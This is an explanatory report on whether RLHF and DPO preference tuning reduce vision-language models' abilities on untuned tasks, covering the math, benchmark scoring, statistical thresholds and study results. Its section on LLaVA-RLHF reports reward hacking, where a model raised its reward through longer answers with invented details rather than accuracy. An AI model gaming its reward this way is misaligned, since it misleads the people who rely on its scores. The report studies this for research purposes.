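# Whether RLHF and DPO make multimodal models less capable on tasks they were not tuned for

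## What do RLHF and DPO change in a multimodal model, and what is the alignment tax?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Developers often train such a model on preferences as a final step. People or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. DPO trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model.

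According to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original purpose of preference training in multimodal models was to reduce hallucinations, which are answers that describe something the image does not show. Later work added safety, conversation and reasoning. But people also use the same models to read receipts, solve geometry problems and answer questions that have no image. When preference training lowers scores on these other tasks, researchers call the loss an alignment tax, a term that comes from text-only models.

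### The parts of the model and the order of training

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector, often only a layer or two, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

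Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, list the components of several preference-tuned models. One joins CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, to Vicuna, a text chatbot. The language part usually has abilities from earlier training. Vicuna could hold a conversation and do simple arithmetic before anyone attached an encoder to it, and it supplies most of the combined model's parameters.

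Yu and colleagues describe three stages of training for the combined model. The first, multimodal pretraining, joins the model's parts, usually using simple pairs of images and captions. The second, visual instruction tuning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, here from varied dialogues about images. The third, preference tuning, uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Yu and colleagues found that most multimodal models of the time stopped after the second stage, but Nguyen and colleagues, writing the same year, named Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-VL as models that had gone through DPO.

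In the last stage of training, developers usually freeze the image encoder and update the language model, sometimes together with the connector. They either update all of the language model's weights or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

A multimodal model uses the same language-model weights to describe pictures, do arithmetic and answer questions about history. Training that makes one picture description more likely than another therefore also affects arithmetic and text-only answers, if only slightly. This is also true of training with LoRA, because the model uses the added matrices for every answer. The other answers can change even if the preference data contained nothing like them, but they do not necessarily get worse.

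### The RLHF objective

Here x is the prompt, meaning the image together with the question, and y is an answer. The model gives the answer a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model.

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model r(x, y) to the preference pairs. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in reward into the chance that a person prefers the chosen answer y⁺ to the rejected answer y⁻:

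P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Reinforcement learning then adjusts π to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average reward of the model's own sampled answers. The second penalizes moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers generated by the tuned model. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely generate.

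β sets how much reward the model loses for moving away from its starting point. A very large β keeps the model almost unchanged, while a β of zero leaves nothing in the objective to stop it from learning to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got the best human ratings at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at both 0 and 2.

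Equal gains in reward also require larger changes in the model's outputs as training goes on. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for much of training, reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Doubling the gain in reward would therefore take about four times the divergence.

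This protection has a gap because the objective averages only over the prompts in the training set. If those prompts all ask for descriptions of photographs, the penalty measures how far the model has moved on that task, and no term in the objective measures changes in its ability to do algebra.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and removed the reward model by algebra. For a fixed reward function, the best possible model, call it q, has a known form:

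q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The distribution q scales up the reference model's probabilities for answers with high reward, then divides by Z(x) so that everything sums to one. It is the best choice because, for each prompt, the objective can be rewritten in terms of q as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals q.

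Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( q(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so the term cancels. Put the model in training, π, in the place of q, take the negative logarithm of the preference probability, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

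loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

For a vision-language model, the formula stays the same, with the image as part of x. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO training needs two models in memory, while classic RLHF needs four. DPO also generates no new answers during training.

In an invented example, an image shows a kettle on a stove. The chosen answer mentions the kettle, and the rejected one adds two cups that are not there. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, so it assigns a higher probability to the hallucinated answer. β is 0.1. The tuned model starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the tuned model gives the chosen answer a log-probability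 of −19 and the rejected one −22. The log-ratios are now +1 and −4, and their difference, 5, multiplied by β is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to 0.474.

Now suppose the chosen answer had gone to −21 and the rejected one to −24. The log-ratios would be −1 and −6, so the bracket would again be 5 and the loss 0.474, even though the model would be less likely to give the good answer than it was before training. Researchers call this fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement.

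The example also shows how β limits drift from the reference model in DPO, which has no separate penalty term. At β = 0.1, the loss fell to 0.474 only when the gap between the log-ratios reached 5, which multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by about 148. At β = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives the same loss and multiplies the odds by only 2.7. Each pair has less effect on training as β times the gap grows, so with a higher β training can settle closer to the reference model. As in RLHF, this restraint applies to the prompts in the data. It is narrower in DPO because the loss is computed on two stored answers per prompt, while RLHF keeps sampling new ones.

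### The alignment tax in text models

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The original sense was broad. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines it as the additional cost of making an aligned AI rather than an unaligned one, which could include money, delay or lost ability.

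In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made the alignment tax measurable. Before using RLHF, they placed a 4,600-word prompt of 14 example conversations in front of the user's text and measured its effect on language and coding tests. Small models generally did worse with the prompt, and large ones did about as well as without it.

The best-known early case in RLHF is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the preferences of about 40 contractors, who then much preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's, but scores fell on several public tests. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter model. "Few-shot" means the prompt contained some worked examples, and "zero-shot" means it contained none.

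| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
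| HellaSwag, choosing a sentence's ending, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results after Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning as a remedy. This restored few-shot SQuADv2 to its earlier level and recovered most of the translation score, with little reduction in human preference. It helped much less on zero-shot DROP.

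Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising the penalty coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, still left some of the loss and sharply reduced the reward. This is roughly what one would expect, since the penalty applies only to customers' prompts.

Bai and colleagues reported almost the opposite a few weeks later. When they asked whether alignment training compromises capability, their answer for large models was an "almost-categorical no". At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average score on a set of language tests in the zero-shot setting and left it level in the few-shot setting. Their small models did suffer what they called severe alignment taxes, and they warned that studying only small models could mislead.

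Model size cannot be the whole explanation, since the InstructGPT model that lost 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 was more than three times as large as the biggest model in Bai and colleagues' study. The studies also used different tests. InstructGPT lost the most on tasks where it had to write out a translation or an answer drawn from a passage, and Bai and colleagues' average included neither kind of task. On HellaSwag, which both studies used, InstructGPT lost only about 3 points in the few-shot setting.

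In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mainly used rejection sampling, which generates several answers, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on it. The model lost more of its earlier abilities as its reward rose. A single before-and-after comparison therefore measures the alignment tax at only one stopping point, and a longer or gentler run on the same data could have given a different result. Of the remedies they compared, averaging the weights from before and after tuning gave the best trade-off between reward and retained abilities.

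Newer text models still show losses of this kind. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of helpfulness preferences raised its alignment score from 61.64 to 65.40 but lowered its average over five general tests from 76.86 to 71.51. Most of the drop came from instruction following (IFEval), which fell by almost 10 points, and school mathematics (GSM8K), which fell by almost 9. The knowledge test MMLU fell by under 3.

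### What the term means now

"Alignment tax" now nearly always refers to lost capability. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains that preference training can lower scores on other tasks. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies it to response homogenization, the tendency of aligned models to give more uniform answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether the definition should include a loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the closely related "safety tax" as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The second approach is better suited to an open question, because a definition that assumes a loss rules out results like those of Bai and colleagues, whose large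 models improved on most of their tests after RLHF.

The alignment tax is a model's score before alignment minus its score after, but studies take the "before" score from different models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model, so its figure includes any damage from SFT. Xiao and colleagues use the SFT model.

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, the tuned model should be compared with the model it started from. InstructGPT shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On zero-shot DROP, the tuned model scored 14.5 points below GPT-3 but only 2.7 below the SFT model, so supervised training accounts for most of the drop. On few-shot SQuADv2, it scored 17.8 points below GPT-3 and 14.0 below the SFT model, so most of the drop came from RLHF. This split is approximate because Ouyang and colleagues started RLHF from a slightly different SFT model than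 the one compared here.

### On-target and off-target tasks

A task is on-target if the preference data included it or was meant to improve it, and off-target otherwise. A drop in score is an alignment tax only if it occurs on an off-target task.

Yu and colleagues describe a dataset of 1,400 hand-corrected samples for tuning vision-language models to hallucinate less. About 41% of the hallucinations in it concern objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers, with attributes and actions among the rest. A test that counts how often the tuned model mentions absent objects is on-target because it measures a behavior the tuning was meant to reduce. If the score does not improve, the tuning has failed at its intended task.

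The same model might also be asked to read the 2019 sales figure from a bar chart. This task is off-target because the dataset wasn't built to teach chart reading. Practice at checking claims against the picture might help the model read the right bar, but a learned reluctance to state details might make it decline to give a figure it could have read.

The boundary between on-target and off-target tasks is not perfectly sharp. Some of the corrections concern numbers, so they are arguably slightly relevant to charts. Whether a benchmark is on-target also depends as much on the tuning data as on the test. Adding a few hundred preference pairs about charts would make a chart benchmark on-target.

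Off-target tasks do not always get worse. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tested a text model with 4 billion parameters, tuned by a variant of DPO on 549 preference pairs about company filings. The model's score fell 3.5 points on the one on-target task, writing a tool call in a fixed format, which 171 of the pairs covered. The other two test tasks were off-target, with no pairs at all. The score fell half a point, which is within noise, on extracting three fields from a passage, but it fell 30 points on sorting a query into one of five categories, where the right answer is a bare label.

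Yuan used LoRA, and training only 0.034% of the model's parameters did not guarantee a small loss. About two thirds of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers, which are very different from a bare label. Yuan notes that the damage followed this mismatch in format but, with only three tasks, does not claim that the mismatch caused it. Though the model was not trained on the extraction task, it may have had an advantage there because at least 81 of the 160 items concerned a company and filing section also used for one of the preference pairs.

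## How can lost ability be told apart from a new answering style or from noise?

Yuan's text model lost 30 points at classifying queries after training on preference pairs that mostly favored long analyses. The score alone does not show whether the model became worse at classifying or only stopped giving the label alone, as the test requires. Most before-and-after results for multimodal models are ambiguous in the same way, to a degree that depends on how each test scores answers.

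### The tests and their scoring rules

In *DA-DPO*, a study of reducing hallucination with DPO, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used seven of the tests common in this literature. The table describes those seven and five other common tests.

| Test | What it asks | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | Open questions about a photograph, with short answers | A script compares the answer with a stored word or phrase |
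| SEED-Bench | About 14,000 multiple-choice questions | Share correct |
| MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on a range of visual skills | Share correct |
| MME | Yes/no questions on perception and cognition | Points, up to 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the image, yes or no | F1, which is high only if the model finds the objects that are there and rarely affirms absent ones |
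| AMBER | Image descriptions and yes/no questions | Rates of hallucination in the descriptions, F1 on the questions |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 open questions that tend to provoke hallucination | GPT-4 grades each answer |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 open tasks in conversation, description and reasoning | GPT-4 rates each answer against one by text-only GPT-4 |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several visual skills | A language model grades each answer |
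| MMMU | College-level exam questions with figures | Share correct, mostly on multiple choice |
| MathVista | Mathematics problems with figures | Share of correct final answers |
| MT-Bench | Text-only conversations | A language model grades each reply |

POPE, AMBER and MMHal-Bench are on-target for a model tuned against hallucination. The others are usually off-target.

Even a yes/no test can measure a model's tendency to give one answer instead of its ability. Rao and Rachuri's *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tested Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, on about 80 questions in the style of POPE. The model answered "no" to nearly all of them, both before and after DPO. Its accuracy before tuning was 63% because most of the correct answers were "no", but its F1 was zero. A change of a few points in that accuracy would reflect only how often the model said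 "no".

### How a new style can lower a score

Suppose a GQA question is "What color is the bus?" and the stored answer is "red". A model that used to reply "red" now replies "It is a red bus with a white roof." A script that requires an exact match marks the new answer wrong, even though the color is still correct. It also marks refusals wrong. On a multiple-choice test, a model can also be marked wrong for writing out the correct option instead of giving its letter.

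Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on eight tasks in turn. The first was ScienceQA, where the expected answer is the letter of an option. After the eighth task, the model's exact-match score on ScienceQA was 2.95%. They then repeated the training with a fifth of each task's examples rewritten into four other answer formats, and the final ScienceQA score was 74.50%. Chen and colleagues call answering in the wrong format "superficial forgetting" and giving a wrong answer in the right format "essential forgetting". Most of the drop on ScienceQA was apparently superficial, though they suggest that the rewriting may also have protected some knowledge.

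Format accounted for only part of the drop in scores. With the rewritten data, the final average across the eight tasks rose from 35.45% to 52.85%, still below the 68.28% the model had averaged when tested on each task right after learning it.

Researchers can also measure a shift in style directly. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to count objects and then asked it for ordinary captions. Some versions began to include counts in their captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more probability a model assigned to number words in captions, the more its performance had dropped on eight unrelated visual tests, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

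Both experiments used supervised training on narrow tasks. There is less evidence on preference training, and it is mixed. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024), a model fine-tuned on its own filtered reasoning answers to one dataset completely lost the ability to give short answers, while a DPO version improved across datasets. On one test, the DPO model scored 76.4 when asked for a direct answer and 84.2 when asked to reason first. Changing only the prompt moved the score by nearly 8 points, more than many of the losses that researchers attribute to tuning.

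DPO does not always lengthen answers. In *VisualDeltas* (2026), the rejected answers came from degraded images and tended to be longer than the chosen ones. After tuning, the model's answers were shorter and its accuracy was higher.

Longer answers can also differ in substance. *CHIRP* (2025) compares long and short answers to 100 GQA questions, graded by hand to remove the effect of string matching. Overall accuracy was similar for sufficiently large models, but the long and short answers tended to be right on different questions. A change of style can therefore turn some correct answers into real mistakes and fix some wrong ones.

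### How a grader can hide a loss

Longer answers may score higher on open-ended tests. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that RLHF often made models more verbose. They warned that automated graders might favor such answers even though the extra text tended to contain more hallucinations, and they added a length penalty to the reward.

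Rao and Rachuri tuned the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with DPO on 1,300 preference pairs about images, then counted how many details from human captions its answers mentioned, up to a maximum of six. The average rose from 2.49 to 2.75. In a length-controlled analysis, they attributed 42% of that gain to longer answers and 58% to better content. A count of correct details can therefore reward length even when no language model grades the answers. Length can instead lower scores on caption tests that penalize unsupported claims. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that long lists raise scores on CAPability, which measures how much a caption covers, and lower them on DetailCaps, which measures whether its claims have support.

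Language-model graders vary more in their verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers, than the usual warnings suggest. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for the bias by adding a reworded copy of a list to an answer that already contained it. Newer graders do better, at least on text. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 graders it tested on MT-Bench, about a tenth of the effects reported in 2023. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families still clearly preferred longer answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

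With images, detail seems to be a larger problem than length. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language graders pairs of answers that people had already ranked. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the picture does not show. One answer acknowledges this, and the other contains an invented name. The grader chose the invented name, although the same model recognized that the image did not contain the answer when asked the question directly.

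Depending on the model, graders were 40.6 to 59.0 points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong. Making the two answers equally long reduced GPT-4o's gap from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so a correction for length would leave most of the gap. On the same set, removing the image lowered the graders' accuracy by less than 3 points. The graders were choosing between two answers, and a grader that scores one answer against a reference may behave differently.

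A grader can also score refusals too highly. *Beyond Raw Videos* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, grading answers about videos, scored a bare "sorry" reply above the answers of real video models. Using GPT-4 as the grader corrected this in most categories.

These effects make it hard to interpret a drop on one test alongside a gain on another. In Qiu and colleagues' study, for example, DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's GQA score from 62.0 to 45.3 and raised its LLaVA-Bench score from 63.8 to 70.5. A more expansive answering style could produce both changes even if the model's visual ability stayed the same. The model may also have lost visual accuracy, if the LLaVA-Bench grader rewarded detail enough to offset the loss.

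### How large a difference chance can produce

A benchmark samples a limited number of questions from all those it might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

For two independent scores of about the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. The difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors to count as significant at the 95% level. With 2,974 questions, about the size of MMBench, and 60% correct, each score has a standard error of 0.90 points. The difference has one of 1.27, and 1.96 × 1.27 is about 2.5 points. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other sizes:

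| Number of questions | Difference needed at about 60% correct |
|---|---|
| 60 | 17.5 points |
| 96 | 13.9 points |
| 2,974 | 2.5 points |
| 14,000 | 1.15 points |

The first row is only a rough guide to LLaVA-Bench, because GPT-4 rates its 60 answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. Even so, a gain or loss of a few points on so few items is weak evidence of a real change. MMHal-Bench has 96 items, so by this measure chance could easily explain the fall in the hallucination rate from 57% to 53% that Qiu and colleagues recorded after DPO.

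The thresholds can also be too low. If several questions concern the same passage or image, a model that misreads it may fail them all, so the test provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. On DROP, the reading test from the InstructGPT comparison, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Why the same questions should be compared in pairs

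Researchers nearly always give both models the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison than the thresholds above. Some questions are harder than others for both models, and a comparison of two averages counts that variation as noise. Taking the difference question by question removes it, so only questions on which the models disagree contribute to the measured difference.

In an invented example, preference tuning turns 6% of 2,974 answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The score falls by 2 points, which is below the 2.5-point threshold. But the paired standard error depends on the share of answers that changed:

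SE = √( (0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²)/2,974 ) = 0.58 points

The paired threshold is therefore 1.96 × 0.58, or 1.1 points, so the same fall is now clearly significant. Pairing should help especially here because a tuned model's answers usually match the original model's on most questions. But pairing requires the individual answers, and most papers publish only averages.

Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the average. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. It also corrects for guessing. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions, and guesses at random when it does not know the answer, gets about 13% of all the questions right by luck. If its knowledge stays the same after training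 but it guesses again, three quarters of those lucky answers should turn wrong, or about 10% of all answers. A tuned model's guesses probably resemble its old ones, so the true figure may be lower.

### Whether the ability is lost or hidden

Even a significant fall in correctly formatted answers does not prove that training erased anything. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can restore lost performance. A single accuracy measurement therefore cannot show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but fails to use it.

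*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tested on text whether a drop in score means lost knowledge. A model's score on an old task collapsed within 150 steps of training on a new one. A recovery procedure raised the score to nearly 100% when applied at that point, and to 96% when applied at the end of the new training. If the model had lost the facts, the recovered score should have been close to zero.

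Multimodal models show similar rebounds. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, scores that fell after training on one skill partly recovered after training on a different one, without further training on the old tasks. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) reports that Janus-Pro's MMBench score dropped to 17.53 after training on a captioning task and later returned to within 0.6% of its peak, but its MMMU score fell from 24.92 to 15.72. All of these models had supervised training, so the results show that ability could also be hidden after preference tuning, but not how often this happens.

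If ordinary prompts no longer bring out an ability, users have still lost it, even if the model retains it. Whether the ability is hidden or gone matters mainly for how to fix it, because a better prompt or a few examples in the old format take far less work than teaching the skill again.

### What a sound comparison needs

As with InstructGPT, the baseline should be the exact checkpoint where preference tuning started. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF scored 13.1 points above the original LLaVA on LLaVA-Bench, but only 7.8 above the improved supervised model that RLHF started from. The choice of baseline matters just as much for this model's scores on general visual tests.

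A supervised control should start from the same checkpoint as the preference-tuned model and train only on the chosen answers, for a similar number of steps. If the control loses as much ability, the answers or the extra training are a more likely cause than the preference method.

Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much the result varies from run to run, but it does not replace a large test. Rao and Rachuri's three runs differed by about 0.04 on their six-point scale, but with 200 questions the baseline score alone had a standard error of about 0.08. Qiu and colleagues used three seeds for their reward curves but did not report how much their benchmark scores varied between seeds.

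Researchers should score each task separately, because a gain on one can cancel a loss on another in a combined score. For each task, they should also check the format of the answers, read a sample of those that changed from right to wrong, count refusals separately, and try a prompt that states the required format. They should give the starting checkpoint the same prompt, because its score may improve too.

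If the loss remains, briefly retraining the model on examples that do not overlap with the test can show whether the ability returns. The checkpoint from before RLHF or DPO needs the same retraining, so that researchers do not mistake new learning for recovery.

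## Does RLHF with a reward model lower scores on general visual tests?

Two studies have tuned vision-language models against a learned reward model and compared them with the checkpoints they started from. The final models' scores on general visual tests rose or fell by about three points at most. A later paper attributes a loss of more than seven points to RLHF, but it compares two models with different training histories.

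### How Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They began with LLaVA-SFT+, their improved version of LLaVA, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. For about $3,000, crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of its answers about images and picked the answer with less hallucination, or the more helpful one if neither contained any.

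The reward model was a copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-SFT+, altered to output a single score. In early runs it sometimes missed hallucinations, which Sun and colleagues attributed to weaknesses inherited from the supervised model. They therefore gave the reward model facts that the model being trained did not receive. These were five human-written captions for ordinary photographs, and written explanations of the correct answer for questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset. They call this method Fact-RLHF.

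The reward also included fixed rules. On questions with a known answer, a correct choice added 2 points and a wrong one added nothing. An unfinished answer lost 8 points. Every 100 tokens of length subtracted about 1.1 points on general questions and about 4.5 on requests for a detailed description, but longer answers received a small bonus on questions that called for complex reasoning.

The reinforcement learning used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and limits how much each update changes the model. Training ran for about 500 steps with LoRA and a β of 0.1. The prompts came from 50,000 conversations about images, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. The multiple-choice and yes/no questions gave the model practice in the formats of MMBench and POPE.

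### Scores before and after

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (% correct) | 52.1 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| POPE (F1) | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench (score relative to GPT-4) | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMHal-Bench (score from 0 to 6) | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench (% of answers with hallucination) | 67 | 68 | 55 | 57 |

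MMBench is the only test here of general visual ability. The smaller model lost 0.7 points on it and the larger one gained 2.6. Sun and colleagues compared the loss to the alignment tax in text models, but it is too small to distinguish from chance. They used MMBench's development set, which has about two fifths of the full test's 2,974 questions. At that size, two independent scores near 60% must differ by about 4 points to be significant, so the larger model's gain may also be due to chance.

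At 13B, all six MMBench skill categories improved, by 1.5 to 3.4 points, which is slight evidence of a real gain. At 7B, logical reasoning fell by 4.1 points, while perception of details across several objects rose by the same amount. Answering style probably explains little of either result, because MMBench uses ChatGPT to match each answer to an option, and a wordy answer can still count as correct.

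Supervised training had a far larger effect than RLHF. Before RLHF, adding human-annotated questions and captions to LLaVA's training data raised the 7B model's MMBench score from 38.7 to 52.1.

The apparent small loss on POPE at both model sizes comes mostly from a shift towards answering "no". Averaged over POPE's three parts, the 7B model's accuracy hardly changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%, while its share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%. The 13B model shows the same pattern. Both models missed more real objects but wrongly reported fewer absent ones, which lowered F1 and left accuracy about level. Crowdworkers who penalize hallucination might well push a model in this direction.

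RLHF did not reduce the share of answers with hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, although reducing hallucinations was its main goal. The average score rose because the scoring also rewards informative answers. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so neither result is strong evidence.

### Reward hacking through longer answers

Sun and colleagues also tuned the 7B model with plain RLHF, in which the reward model received only the image, the question and the answer.

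| Training of the 7B model | Size of reward model | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 52.1 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points, left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged and lowered the MMBench score by 3.2 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on MMHal-Bench to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Here the model wrote longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

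This can happen even if nobody sets out to reward length. Suppose the model samples two descriptions of a street. One is short and correct. The other looks more helpful because it adds a parked truck, a shop sign and a man with an umbrella, but the man is not in the image. If the reward model does not detect the error, it scores the longer description higher, and the update makes both added detail and invented content more likely. The next samples start out longer, and the process repeats. The KL penalty slows this but does not prevent it as long as each gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

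The reward model had limited ability to catch such errors. *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* (Li, Lin and Pei, 2024) reports that its accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Captions help because, if none of five descriptions of the street mentions a man with an umbrella, the reward model can use them to give a lower score to a response that does. The length penalty reduces the reward for padding.

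Fact-RLHF did not remove every doubtful detail from the model's answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a sign in the photograph reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer places the scene at an airport in Houston. The tuned model's answer identifies the airport as George Bush Intercontinental Airport and includes the claim that this name is on the sign. Sun and colleagues present the answer as an example of greater helpfulness.

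The reason MMBench fell under plain RLHF is less clear. Reward hacking through length explains the MMHal-Bench result well, but MMBench scores do not directly depend on length. The recovery from 48.9 to 51.4 is also hard to interpret because Fact-RLHF introduced the captions, the length penalty and the reward for correct choices together, and Sun and colleagues did not test them separately. The reward for correct choices could account for the recovery by itself, since it gave the model practice with multiple-choice questions. In supervised training, adding A-OKVQA alone had raised MMBench by 9.8 points. The 2.5-point recovery could also be chance, given the size of the test.

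Plain RLHF did not always lower MMBench scores either. When Sun and colleagues applied it to a 7B model without the extra supervised data, the score rose from 38.7 to 40.0.

### The supposed fall from 67.4 to 60.1

Li and colleagues tuned a different model with DPO and reported a smaller alignment tax than with earlier RLHF. As evidence, they cited a "notable drop from 67.4 to 60.1" on MMBench for LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF-13B did score 60.1, but 67.4 is the score of LLaVA-1.5-13B, which Sun and colleagues did not tune.

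| Model used as the "before" score | Before | LLaVA-RLHF-13B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, used by Li and colleagues | 67.4 | 60.1 | −7.3 |
| LLaVA-SFT+-13B, the actual starting point | 57.5 | 60.1 | +2.6 |
| Original LLaVA-13B | 47.5 | 60.1 | +12.6 |

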